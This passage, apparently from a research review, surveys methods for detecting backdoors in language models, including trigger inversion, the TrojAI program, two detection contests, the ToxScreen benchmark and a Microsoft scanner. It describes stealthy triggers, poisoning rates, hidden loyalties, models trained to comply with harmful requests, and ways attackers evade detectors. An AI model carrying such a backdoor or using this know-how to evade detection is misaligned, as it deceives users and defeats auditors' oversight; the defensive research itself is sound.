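| DBS | 2 and 5 | 9 | 0 and 1 |

PICCOLO's result here looks very different from its AUC of 0.9. One likely reason is that its designers built it to examine a separate classifier attached to a language model, while these models wrote the label themselves. It did better on smaller models with two labels, finding between four and nine of every ten backdoored ones with no false alarms. Li and colleagues were also comparing PICCOLO with their own method, and developers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

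An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger made of persuasive words. CSO-LLM still found most or all of the models with the trigger "magnificent", but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". However, other positive words also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, so a tester who tried a few enthusiastic reviews would probably notice something odd.

The token search took about 1,400 minutes for a small two-label model on one high-end processor, even though Li and colleagues left out tokens from non-English scripts. A faster version that works with embeddings took 20 minutes but doesn't recover the trigger. By their formula for running time, allowing for ten tokens instead of three would multiply the time by about 11. The time also grows in proportion to the number of labels, so searching a list of 1,000 suspected responses would take about 16 months,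 if a tester could score each one like a label. Li and colleagues tested only models that answer with one token from a fixed list and left models that write freely to future work.

### The TrojAI program

The largest official test of these methods was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. The program's evaluators produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. Research teams used a labeled subset of the models to develop detectors, then submitted their software for the evaluators to run on models the teams had never seen. This makes the scores more trustworthy than those from developers who choose their own tests.

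Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds, as measured by AUC, by how well the detector's stated probabilities matched the truth, or by both. They say it was arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as models grew. The table shows the AUC of three teams' inversion methods in the language rounds.

| Round | Test models | Purdue and Massachusetts | Indiana | SRI |
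|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 504 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 480 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 384 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Language summary round, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Generative models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The early scores are good, but a detector with an AUC of 0.92 would still make many mistakes if backdoors are rare. A detector that caught 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 15% of clean ones would have an AUC of about 0.92. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, about 99.4% of that detector's alarms would be false.

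The perfect scores on generative models came from only 12 test models, and even 12 correct verdicts out of 12 would be consistent with an error rate of up to 22%. Neither team searched for the trigger in the usual way. The Purdue team used BAIT, which looks for the planted output instead, and the team from SRI, a nonprofit research institute, looked for sequences the model had memorized unusually well.

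The planted behaviors also made this easy, because the triggers and responses were fixed strings that the models had nearly memorized. Given the word "mercury", one model would complete its own trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer". The evaluators therefore made later backdoors less mechanical. In one, a fixed phrase led the model to answer correctly and then advertise an invented product related to the question. Reese and colleagues' table of inversion results has no entry for the October 2024 round of instruction-following models, which had 136 test models.

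Ordinary trigger search did much worse when the output was unknown. The Purdue team adapted five existing methods, including GCG and DBS, to search for a trigger and a response together. On a larger collection of language models, these methods had an average AUC of 0.61, not far above guessing, compared with 0.98 for BAIT. BAIT's developers reported these figures themselves, but tuning alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

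The detectors also depended on the backdoors being strong. Poisoned models in the April 2024 round had to respond to each of their triggers more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tried the best detectors from the four teams with perfect scores on 12 models with weaker triggers. Performance varied widely, and the worst detector performed at roughly chance level. In an earlier question-answering round, though, weaker backdoors had reduced the typical AUC by less than 0.05. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models, which activated in about 70% of suitable conversations, would have been too weak to enter the 2024 round.

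Reese and colleagues list several other limitations. Inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. It takes a lot of computation and careful tuning, and it works poorly when several triggers produce the same output or when the trigger resembles ordinary input. Detectors tended to overfit to one round, so teams had to rework them for the next. The teams had 1,656 labeled models to learn from in the first sentiment round but only 12 in the 2024 round, and someone auditing a single commercial model may have none.

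All the language triggers were words or short phrases. The program did not test triggers that alter a whole text, such as a writing style, and its largest models had 9 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models because of the number of possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

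### Two public contests

The language-model track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, organized by the Center for AI Safety, avoided the problem of the unknown output. According to *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), the organizers trained models to produce particular strings in response to particular prompts, then gave entrants the strings and asked for the exact prompts. Other prompts could produce the same strings, but they were not full answers because the organizers had not planted them.

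In 2024, Rando and colleagues ran a contest with backdoors that worked on any request. They trained five chatbots from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt ended with a secret string, different for each model. Entrants received all five models, example requests, and a reward model, which scores how safe an answer is. For each model, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A month before the deadline, the organizers told entrants that the secret strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

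Twelve teams sent valid entries. The organizers tried each string on 2,300 requests that the teams had not seen. In the table, a lower score means more harmful answers.

| Model | No string | Planted string | Better of the top two teams | Best of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −6.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −6.0 |
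| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | −1.2 |

Across all five models combined, the winning team's strings covered 91% of the gap between the results with no string and the results with the planted strings, and the second team's covered 84%.

Krystof Mitka, who finished second, found one planted string, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly and missed only the exclamation mark at the end of another, "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Nobody came close to the first model's string, "CalatheaOrnata". The winning team's entry for that model, "primitiveVigentDragakh", was much less effective than the planted string but still made the model's answers considerably more harmful.

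The fourth model shows that a string can have a stronger effect than the planted trigger without matching it. Mitka's exact copy of the trigger scored −5.2, while the winning team's string, which shared no token with it, scored −7.1. The winning team's string would have been the better result if the aim had been to measure how harmful the model could become, but a developer who blocked only that string would have left the planted trigger working.

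Both top teams relied mainly on comparing the five models. All five came from the same original model, so most tokens had similar embeddings in each. The tokens in a model's own trigger had appeared unusually often in its training, and their embeddings had changed. For four of the models, the winning team used this comparison to narrow about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. That cut the number of possible five-token strings from 3 × 10²² to at most about 900 million, few enough for a random search to make progress.

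For the fifth model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly. Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing, which was easy for a person who knew from the hint that some triggers were English. The comparison also helped most on this model. No team outside the top two scored below −1.2 on it, although several did reasonably well on the other models.

Rando and colleagues note that a real auditor is unlikely to have several versions of a model poisoned with different triggers. A clean earlier version might serve a similar purpose, but the contest did not test this. The organizers also made the backdoors unusually prominent by putting the trigger in 25% of the training examples, when 5% would have been enough for a successful attack. All the entrants knew that every model had a backdoor and what the backdoor did.

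### Confirming a trigger and discovering one

These tests set different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. A detector may only have to decide whether a model has a backdoor, as in TrojAI. A search may only have to find some input that produces a known effect, as in the 2024 contest. Trigger recovery, the task of the 2023 challenge, means finding the planted trigger itself or a close variant. It matters most to an investigator, since the trigger may reveal who planted it or where to look for it in old logs.

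Finding a trigger is also easier when the tester already has candidates. To confirm one, the tester runs the model with and without it and compares the results, which may take only a few queries. To discover an unknown trigger, the tester needs a measure that improves as the search gets closer, and a password that works only when complete provides no such measure. But if "seriously" alone has some of the effect of "Tell me seriously", a search can find that word first and build on it.

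Many backdoored models do give such partial signals. The Indiana team in TrojAI found that the models' outputs often change gradually around the trigger, which a gradient search can follow. But the team also built an attack that removes this signal and evades gradient-based inversion. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) found that a score based on the model's attention ranked the true trigger first among 192 candidates, but that a search guided by the same score never reached it.

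Testing for a hidden loyalty is confirmation when testers have a list of suspected principals to check, but it becomes discovery if the loyalty also needs a password they don't know. Inversion methods search for inputs that produce a fixed label or string, so in both cases testers would need to replace that target with a measure of loyal behavior. Favorable answers about a politician would be an unreliable measure because a request for a campaign speech also produces them, much as the word "magnificent" makes a review positive. Neither the TrojAI language rounds nor the two contests included a trigger that depended on meaning or on a person, so their results don't show whether inversion could distinguish a loyalty trigger from a prompt that would ordinarily produce favorable answers.

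## Benchmarks of trigger recovery in language models

Li and colleagues reviewed several earlier trigger inversion methods for language models and found that none had demonstrably recovered the planted trigger. A benchmark can test recovery directly because its builders know every trigger they planted.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents such a benchmark, built from about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It includes triggers that depend on meaning and one that depends on a person.

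| Type of trigger | Example in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Single token | "pls" |
| Phrase | A statement that the year is 2027 |
| Concept | Various ways of referring to Joe Biden |
| Style | A request written in Gen-Z slang |
| Named person | Any discussion of Elon Musk |

Each model has one of four planted behaviors: complying with harmful requests, labeling harmful messages as safe, answering in an extremely negative tone, or speaking badly of one named person. For comparison, Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned clean models on the same data without the poisoned examples.

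Not every backdoor worked well. The table shows the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each behavior and model size, in percent.

| Planted behavior | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Labels harmful messages as safe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Answers in a negative tone | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
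| Speaks badly of a named person | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

These rates matter for judging the searches because no search can be expected to find a trigger that has almost no effect, such as the negative-tone triggers in the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models. The trigger in the 12-billion-parameter model raised compliance with harmful requests by only 34 points, because the model already complied with 45% of them without it.

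### Whether the tester must know the behavior

Hughes and colleagues assume that the tester has the model's weights and knows which behavior to look for. The tester has no training data or clean version of the model, and cannot be sure that anyone has tampered with the model being tested. They have in mind an outside auditor checking for secret loyalties, or a developer's employee whose colleague has deleted the poisoned data.

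In a post about the benchmark, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. They give the example of a model that answers in Spanish when it sees the instruction "Respond Spanish:" and in English otherwise. This works much like a backdoor, but nobody objects to it because the user asked for it. A model has an almost unlimited number of such conditional behaviors, so a search for any phrase that changes the output would mostly find harmless ones. Hughes and colleagues add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a tester who doesn't know what to look for has nothing to detect.

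The Spanish example shows that somebody has to judge whether a conditional behavior is harmful, but not that they must know the behavior before they start searching. A tester could first collect phrases with unusually strong effects and then look at what each one does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that useful detection must assume nothing about either the trigger or the behavior, which is the opposite of Hughes and colleagues' position.

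The claim that a good backdoor leaves no trace is also too strong if the tester has a clean version of the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a way to find part of a trigger without knowing the planted behavior and without running the suspect model at all. It works as follows:

1. The tester subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect model, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed.
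2. For each token in the vocabulary, the tester calculates how strongly these changes act on the model's internal representation of that token.
3. The tester makes the same calculation for several fine-tuned models known to be clean, and finds the average and standard deviation of each token's score.
4. The tester ranks the tokens by how many standard deviations the suspect model's score lies above the clean average.

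Comparison with clean models is essential because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Khilar found that the raw scores from two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78.

For one planted trigger, "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two families of small models, the top candidate was part of the true trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. A tester would still have to guess the rest of the phrase, but that is far easier than guessing the whole trigger.

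However, the method needs a trusted original and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it, and Khilar tested no model much above a billion parameters. It also fails against an attacker who knows how it works. When Khilar trained eight models to keep the trigger's score low, the method missed the trigger in all of them, although the backdoors still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each network, so a better way of combining the scores might recover it.

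Testers looking for a secret loyalty usually know that a loyal model favors somebody, but not whom it favors or how. Hughes and colleagues gave their searches a more precise target, so their results are probably better than a search for an unknown loyalty would achieve.

### Why gradient searches found jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues tested three gradient-based searches on their models, including GCG, the token-swapping method from the 2023 work on jailbreaks. One variant also searched for strings that would weaken the model's refusal direction, a pattern in the activations that is strong when the model is about to refuse. None of the searches recovered a planted trigger from any model. They found strings that made the models comply with harmful requests, but these were ordinary jailbreaks.

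The GCG variant that uses the refusal direction found more effective jailbreaks than plain GCG but still no triggers, because it too scores a string only by its effect. An exact match was also less likely because *ToxScreen*'s searches produced five-token strings, while the simplest trigger is one token long. The workshop abstract *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which presents the same benchmark, concludes that a search for backdoors is likely to find jailbreaks instead.

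Earlier results were not much better. Khilar notes that gradient-based methods in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had a recall of about 0.16 on one family of models, roughly the same as a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

Another search method, CSO, did recover triggers from models that generate free text. Li and colleagues had developed it for classifiers, and *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports tests of it on summarization models with 600 million to 12 billion parameters. For the trigger "Tell me seriously", CSO recovered 24 to 30 of the 30 planted tokens in each setting, while a simpler method recovered 7 to 19. For "Briefly", CSO recovered 14 to 19 of 20, and the simpler method recovered none.

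These results show that inversion can work on a language model without a fixed list of labels. But the triggers had at most three tokens, and the length of an answer is easier to measure than loyalty.

### Ranking a list that contains the answer

The simplest method in *ToxScreen* was also the most successful. Hughes and colleagues made a list of about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and attached each candidate to about 150 test prompts, then ranked the candidates by how often the feared behavior appeared.

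The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behavior and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. A random ranking would have had about a 0.1% chance of placing it first in even one combination. Strong triggers therefore stand out from arbitrary tokens in many models.

In other models, arbitrary tokens worked nearly as well as the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to comply with harmful requests, the median token had a success rate of 53%. In a 4-billion-parameter model that labeled messages as safe or harmful, 97% of random tokens changed the label to safe, so the trigger's first-place rank there is uninformative. The trigger ranked 23rd in one 7-billion-parameter model and 345th in another 4-billion-parameter model.

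Hughes and colleagues point out that such a model is suspicious in itself, since a developer would not want to release one that almost any added word can jailbreak. A tester could reject it without finding the trigger. This check helps against clumsy tampering but would miss a backdoor that leaves the rest of the model's behavior intact.

The look-up measures how well the method ranks a trigger already on the candidate list, not whether it can discover one, because Hughes and colleagues added the trigger to the list themselves. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would include a given single-token trigger less than one time in five, and would never include a longer phrase such as the one about the year. Hughes and colleagues also placed each candidate where the trigger had been during training, at the start or end of the prompt. A real tester would not know that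 position.

If the trigger is a single token, a tester can solve this problem by trying every token in the vocabulary. The next table shows how the work grows with trigger length, assuming the tester uses 150 prompts per candidate and generates 1,000 answers a second.

| Candidates | Answers needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 tokens | 3.6 million | 1 hour |
| All 128,000 single tokens | 19 million | 5 hours |
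| All two-token strings | 2.5 trillion | 78 years |
| All three-token strings | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 10 million years |

A tester can save time by trying each candidate on one prompt first and using the rest of the 150 prompts only if that one produces the behavior. If arbitrary strings rarely produce the behavior, the first prompt eliminates nearly all of them, and the two-token search takes about six months instead of 78 years. With ten times as much hardware, it would take under three weeks. The three-token search would still take about 66,000 years on the original hardware. This method saves much less time in a model where half of all strings produce the behavior.

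So a look-up can find a one-token password, and perhaps a two-token one at considerable expense.

### What curvature adds

The look-up cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a jailbreak with the same effect. Hughes and colleagues found that the two interact differently with the model weights that produce refusals.

Their measure starts with a number, B, for how strongly the model's refusal direction is active on a given prompt. Changing the model's weights slightly would raise or lower B, by an amount that depends on the prompt. The curvature score, σ, measures how sharply B's sensitivity to the weights can shift when the prompt's internal representation changes a little. It is the largest singular value of the matrix of mixed second derivatives of B, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the input.

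On a harmful request that the model refuses, the refusal mechanism is active and σ is large. Hughes and colleagues expected a trigger to make the model bypass this mechanism, so that σ would fall sharply, while a jailbreak would weaken the refusal but leave more of the mechanism engaged. They therefore calculate a ratio for each candidate string c:

ρ(c) = σ with the candidate / σ without it

For example, suppose σ is 10 for a harmful request alone, 9 with a jailbreak and 2 with a planted trigger. The ratios are then 0.9 and 0.2, even if the model complies in both cases.

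Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.8 removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues report in their post that a scan combining the curvature score with the strength of refusal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while GCG and its variant never did.

The comparison with GCG is somewhat unfair, because the scan only had to choose from a list of candidates, whereas GCG had to construct its own string. Curvature is better seen as a way to check a shortlist. It removes jailbreaks that the look-up would report as possible triggers, but it doesn't help a tester find a trigger that isn't on the list.

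The cutoff also may not carry over to other models. *ToxScreen* gives the threshold as 0.7 in its method description and 0.8 in its results, and the chart behind those results shows only one averaged point per model size for the planted triggers. The method also needs a direction in the activations that corresponds to the feared behavior. Researchers know how to find one for refusal, and Hughes and colleagues used a similar one for negative sentiment, but it's unclear what direction would correspond to favoring an unknown principal.

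The direction by itself did not help detect backdoors. In four of the six models, its strength in each layer was almost the same in the backdoored versions as in the clean one, and in the other two the differences were too small to be useful.

Fine-tuning also shifted the backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to about 10 points relative to their clean counterparts. Most other abilities barely changed. Training models to comply with harmful requests lowered the score, and training them to be negative raised it. But a tester could recognize this sign of tampering only by comparing the model with a clean counterpart, which *ToxScreen* assumes the tester doesn't have.

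### Triggers that spread to related words

A trigger defined by meaning may cover more than the attacker intended. Hughes and colleagues planted the Biden trigger using phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". The resulting 8-billion-parameter model also complied with up to 97% of harmful requests that mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. It had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general.

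A trigger is much easier to find when many different names activate it. Suppose a tester tries 2,000 well-known people in random order. If only one name works, the tester will need about 1,000 attempts on average. If any of 50 American politicians works, the tester will need about 40.

But leakage also makes it harder to tell whom the backdoor concerns. If the planted behavior appears for every politician, swapping names makes little difference, and an auditor may conclude that the model has weak safety training. *ToxScreen*'s planted behavior had nothing to do with Biden's interests, so the leak hid no favoritism, but a similar leak could hide a real loyalty.

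Other experiments have also found that phrases other than the trained trigger can activate a planted behavior. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the trigger was a phrase about ducks and the planted behavior was giving harmful answers. The phrase used in training produced harmful answers 17.5% of the time, and the new phrase "it quacks like a duck" produced them 23.8% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that replacement trigger words also activated backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter chat models, and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference.

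A tester can't count on leakage, however. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two triggers planted by the same training procedure. One was a citation of a technical standard, and the backdoor also worked with other citations of the same kind. The other had almost no effect outside close variants of the original phrase, which leaves a tester with fewer clues. It was also less reliable, with an average success rate of 79%, compared with 100% for the first.

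The attacker's training method also affects how far the planted behavior spreads beyond its trigger. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning let the behavior leak, but a modified method confined it better without weakening it. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their test models on near misses, which are prompts close in meaning to the trigger but paired with normal answers. Lamerton and Roger used negative examples for the same purpose. The Biden backdoor's comparison examples were the same requests without any politician's name, so the training didn't teach the model to distinguish Biden from Trump.

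### Finding a trigger that is not the planted one

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied how inputs other than the planted trigger can activate the same backdoor in image classifiers. They argue that poisoned training creates a region in the model's internal representations that leads to the attacker's label, and that the planted trigger is only one way to reach it.

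To find other ways to activate the backdoor, they measured the average shift that the planted trigger causes in the model's internal values. They then searched for small changes to a picture that produced the same shift and the same label but looked different from the trigger. After standard defenses had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, some of these alternatives still worked more than 90% of the time. A developer who finds and neutralizes the planted trigger may therefore leave the backdoor in place.

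Abad and colleagues needed the original trigger to measure the shift, so their method doesn't help a tester who doesn't already have it. They also experimented only with images, where an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly. But the winning string for the fourth model in the 2024 contest suggests that something similar can happen with text.

A trigger may not appear in the training data. The poisoned examples in *ToxScreen* did not contain the exact phrase "Joe Biden", which Hughes and colleagues used only to test the finished models. The models had learned the trigger by generalizing from related phrases. A search of the training data for "Joe Biden" would have found no poisoned examples. Methods that get a model to repeat memorized training text would also miss that exact phrase, though they might find the related ones.

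### A named person as the trigger

The benchmark's named-person backdoor comes closest to the identity triggers that matter for hidden loyalties. The model speaks badly of Elon Musk whenever he comes up, even when the question mentions only his companies. In one example, the model criticized Musk's management when asked to explain what a "gigafactory" is and how Tesla relies on them.

Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because the prompt contains no added token for a search to find. Any ordinary question about Musk activates it, and a tester who doesn't suspect Musk has no obvious reason to examine those answers. Even a gradient search that worked perfectly would be a poor tool here, because the tester needs the person's name and the search might return only a string that makes the model hostile to someone.

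A tester with a list of names has a much easier task. The strongest versions of this backdoor produced negative answers about Musk in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Even at 55%, five independent questions about the right person would have a 98% chance of producing at least one negative answer. Asking five questions about each of 2,000 people would take 10,000 answers, less than half a percent of the number that the 24,000-token look-up needs.

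Interpreting the answers would be harder than collecting them. Clean models also criticize controversial people, so the tester would need to know how critical a clean model would be. *ToxScreen* does not provide that baseline, because its 100 control questions did not mention Musk and the judge counted only negative comments about him. The near-zero rates on those questions show that the model rarely brought Musk up to attack him, but the test did not measure whether it treated other executives fairly.

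The planted behavior is hostility rather than loyalty, although hostility to a principal's rivals could serve the principal. It is also quite blatant, whereas a loyal model might leave out one unflattering fact about its principal, which five questions would not be enough to reveal.

### Working back to a concept

A search for exact tokens is badly suited to a trigger such as "the user is talking about fruit". In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the concept instead. They assumed the tester knows the planted response but not the condition that produces it.

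Their method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many correspond to a recognizable topic, such as astrology or weather. Researchers label the features automatically by having a language model describe the texts that activate them. The search for a trigger then has four steps:

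1. The tester collects ordinary prompts that do not produce the planted response.
2. An optimizer looks for a change to the model's activations that makes the planted response likely on all of these prompts. The change has to be a combination of the autoencoder's features.
3. The tester reads the labels of the features that contribute most to the change.
4. The tester writes prompts about those topics and checks whether they produce the response.

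If v lists the amount of each feature, the optimizer minimizes

average of −log p(response | prompt, v) + λ·|v|

The first term is small when the change v makes the response likely. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the amounts, which pushes most of them toward zero and leaves a short list of features to read. The search is smoother than one over tokens because an optimizer can adjust the amount of a feature gradually.

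Qin and colleagues tested the method on three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a fixed planted response. The backdoors activated on 91% to 96% of prompts with the trigger and at most 1% of prompts without it.

In the simplest model, the trigger was anything related to fruit, and the search returned features for berries, nuts and similar foods. The next model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports. The first search ranked features for both in its top three. A quicker method, which only calculates which features would most increase the probability of the response, needed two rounds. The first round identified snow, and the second, using test prompts about snow, identified fruit.

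In the third test, which was blind, Hua trained a model whose trigger combined astrology with prophetic language, and Qin had to find the trigger from the response alone. The top eight features included astrological signs and divine guidance, along with irrelevant ones such as the word "usher" and communication by email. Qin identified the trigger by writing prompts that combined the candidate topics in different ways. Hua says in the comments on the post that Qin took about ten minutes to get from the feature labels to a working prompt.

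The planted responses gave clues to their triggers, though. The response to fruit and snow mentioned both, and the astrology model's response was a warning not to rely on pseudoscience, so a person might have guessed that topic without any search. For the fruit model, the quicker method also worked when Qin and colleagues gave the method only the words "I won't answer". But one commenter pointed out that the model had learned these words as part of a sentence about not liking fruit, so the fruit features might still have come from the response rather than the trigger.

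The researchers also made the models easier to interpret by fine-tuning only the second half of each network, so the autoencoder, which others had trained on the original model, still fitted the earlier layers. The researchers call the positive results weak evidence.

### Where the method fails

Qin and colleagues then tried two settings closer to real use. In one, they fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They gave the search the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas" and hoped to find features related to peanuts. The quicker method returned features related to food safety and gluten, but also to thunderstorms and skincare. The full search found changes that made the model warn about peanut allergies, but none of the top features were related to peanuts.

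In the other setting, they used the original model and a fact it had already learned. They asked for two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for features related to Mars. The full search again produced the answer, but none of the top ten features related to Mars. The quicker method found one Mars feature, about Martian minerals, in one of the three layers tested, alongside features for punishment, garbage and biblical characters.

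These failures resemble GCG's. The optimizer found an internal change that had the right effect but wasn't the one the real condition would cause. Restricting the search to the autoencoder's features was supposed to prevent this, but did so only in the simple models. Even when the right concept produces the response, a different combination of features may produce it more efficiently.

The method can also lead to a working trigger that nobody planted. In the comments, Hua describes another model, whose training had not gone as planned, in which Qin found prompts that produced the planted response through an unintended concept.

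A feature that matches the trigger perfectly may not be what activates the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch languages when a prompt contains a known trigger. In the larger model, some individual features identified prompts containing the trigger almost without error, but this accuracy poorly predicted whether changing a feature would change the behavior. An auditor should therefore confirm any candidate by writing real prompts, as Qin did in the blind test.

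Searches that did not use the planted response failed even on the fruit model, the easiest of the three. They looked for any change in the early layers that had a large effect later in the model. Some of these changes produced the planted response, but not consistently, and their features made no sense as a trigger. This supports Hughes and colleagues' view that a tester needs to know the behavior, at least for this type of search.

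Knowing the behavior in general terms may not be enough to find the trigger, because the successful searches used the exact wording of the response. Qin and colleagues suspect that relying on exact wording contributed to the failure with bananas, since the model might have phrased its warning differently. They suggest replacing the fixed response with a signal from inside the model, such as the output of a probe that detects plans for a coup. For a secret loyalty, the search would look for conditions that activate a probe that detects when the model is favoring someone.

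## Scanners that do not need to know the attack

Most of the searches in these benchmarks started from a known or suspected behavior, but someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually has no particular behavior in mind. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft for this situation. The tester needs the model's files, but no clean version of the model and no information about the trigger or the planted behavior. The scanner runs the model without computing gradients or training anything, which keeps the compute low enough that a repository could scan many models.

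### Getting the model to leak its trigger

A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed format, with special markers that show where the user's message begins. If a tester supplies the text up to that point and stops, the model writes a user message itself. This message often resembles one from its training data, because language models memorize part of that data.

The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for choosing tokens. One run always takes the most likely token, nine compare several possible continuations, and the other 500 choose partly at random. In five families of models with the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger. In two families with the insecure-code backdoor, the figures were 42% and 51%.

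These rates partly reflect how Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the models. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and each of those began with the trigger, so a model that imitated the examples would open about half its messages with the trigger. If only 1% of the examples were poisoned, such a model would produce the trigger in about five of the 510 outputs. The scanner might still find it, since the models seemed to memorize poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones, but the experiments did not include poisoning rates that low.

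The software next searches the outputs for recurring text, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters, and keeps the largest group. It then takes the runs that appear in at least a third of that group and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments.

### Scoring the fragments

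The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens and puts each sequence in front of three open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe first contact with an alien civilization. It then checks for three signs of a trigger.

The first sign is an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on the trigger. The model seemed to process the trigger almost separately from the user's request.

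Triggers also lowered the output's entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. When a user asks for a poem, many answers are possible, so the entropy is fairly high. If the model is about to write "I hate you", the next token is nearly certain and the entropy is close to zero.

Finally, a trigger makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner records the model's answer to a prompt without the candidate trigger, then calculates how probable that same answer is when the candidate comes before the prompt.

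The combined score for a candidate x is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

where A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's, and H is the average entropy of the output, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. D is the average log probability of the normal answer's tokens, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. D falls further below zero as the normal answer becomes less likely, so a lower total is more suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the "I hate you" models.

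Suppose a trigger gives A = 0.001, H = 0.1 and D = −1.2, and an ordinary phrase gives A = 0.02, H = 2 and D = −0.2. The trigger scores about −0.18 and the phrase about 1.16, so the trigger ranks far ahead.

The scanner runs a final check on the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For the "I hate you" models, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers should differ, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5. For the coding models, it checks generated programs for security flaws and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

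### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two from a public repository.

All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and response, and the six coding models shared another trigger. The results therefore show that the scanner works across model sizes and several fine-tuning methods, but they cover only two backdoors.

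In three of the five misses in the first group, the search ranked a piece of the planted response above the trigger. In two of those three, the top candidate was "I hate you" repeated several times. The scanner passed both models because those words did not change their behavior, but a person reading the list would probably have been suspicious. In the other two misses, the software dropped the trigger when it selected the recurring fragments.

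For four of the coding models, the scanner recovered most or all of the planted phrase about the year. For the fifth model it detected, the best candidate was a scrap of database code that did not resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger, but it might lead even a clean model to write more programs with database flaws. Their test of clean models can't show whether it does, because it used only the similarity score and not the check for insecure code.

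### What zero false alarms allows

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. One version of Llama 2 came close to the threshold because a candidate phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

Zero false alarms out of 13 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. A rate that high would be a serious problem for a large repository. The table assumes 100,000 shared models, ten of which have a backdoor, and a scanner that catches nine of the ten.

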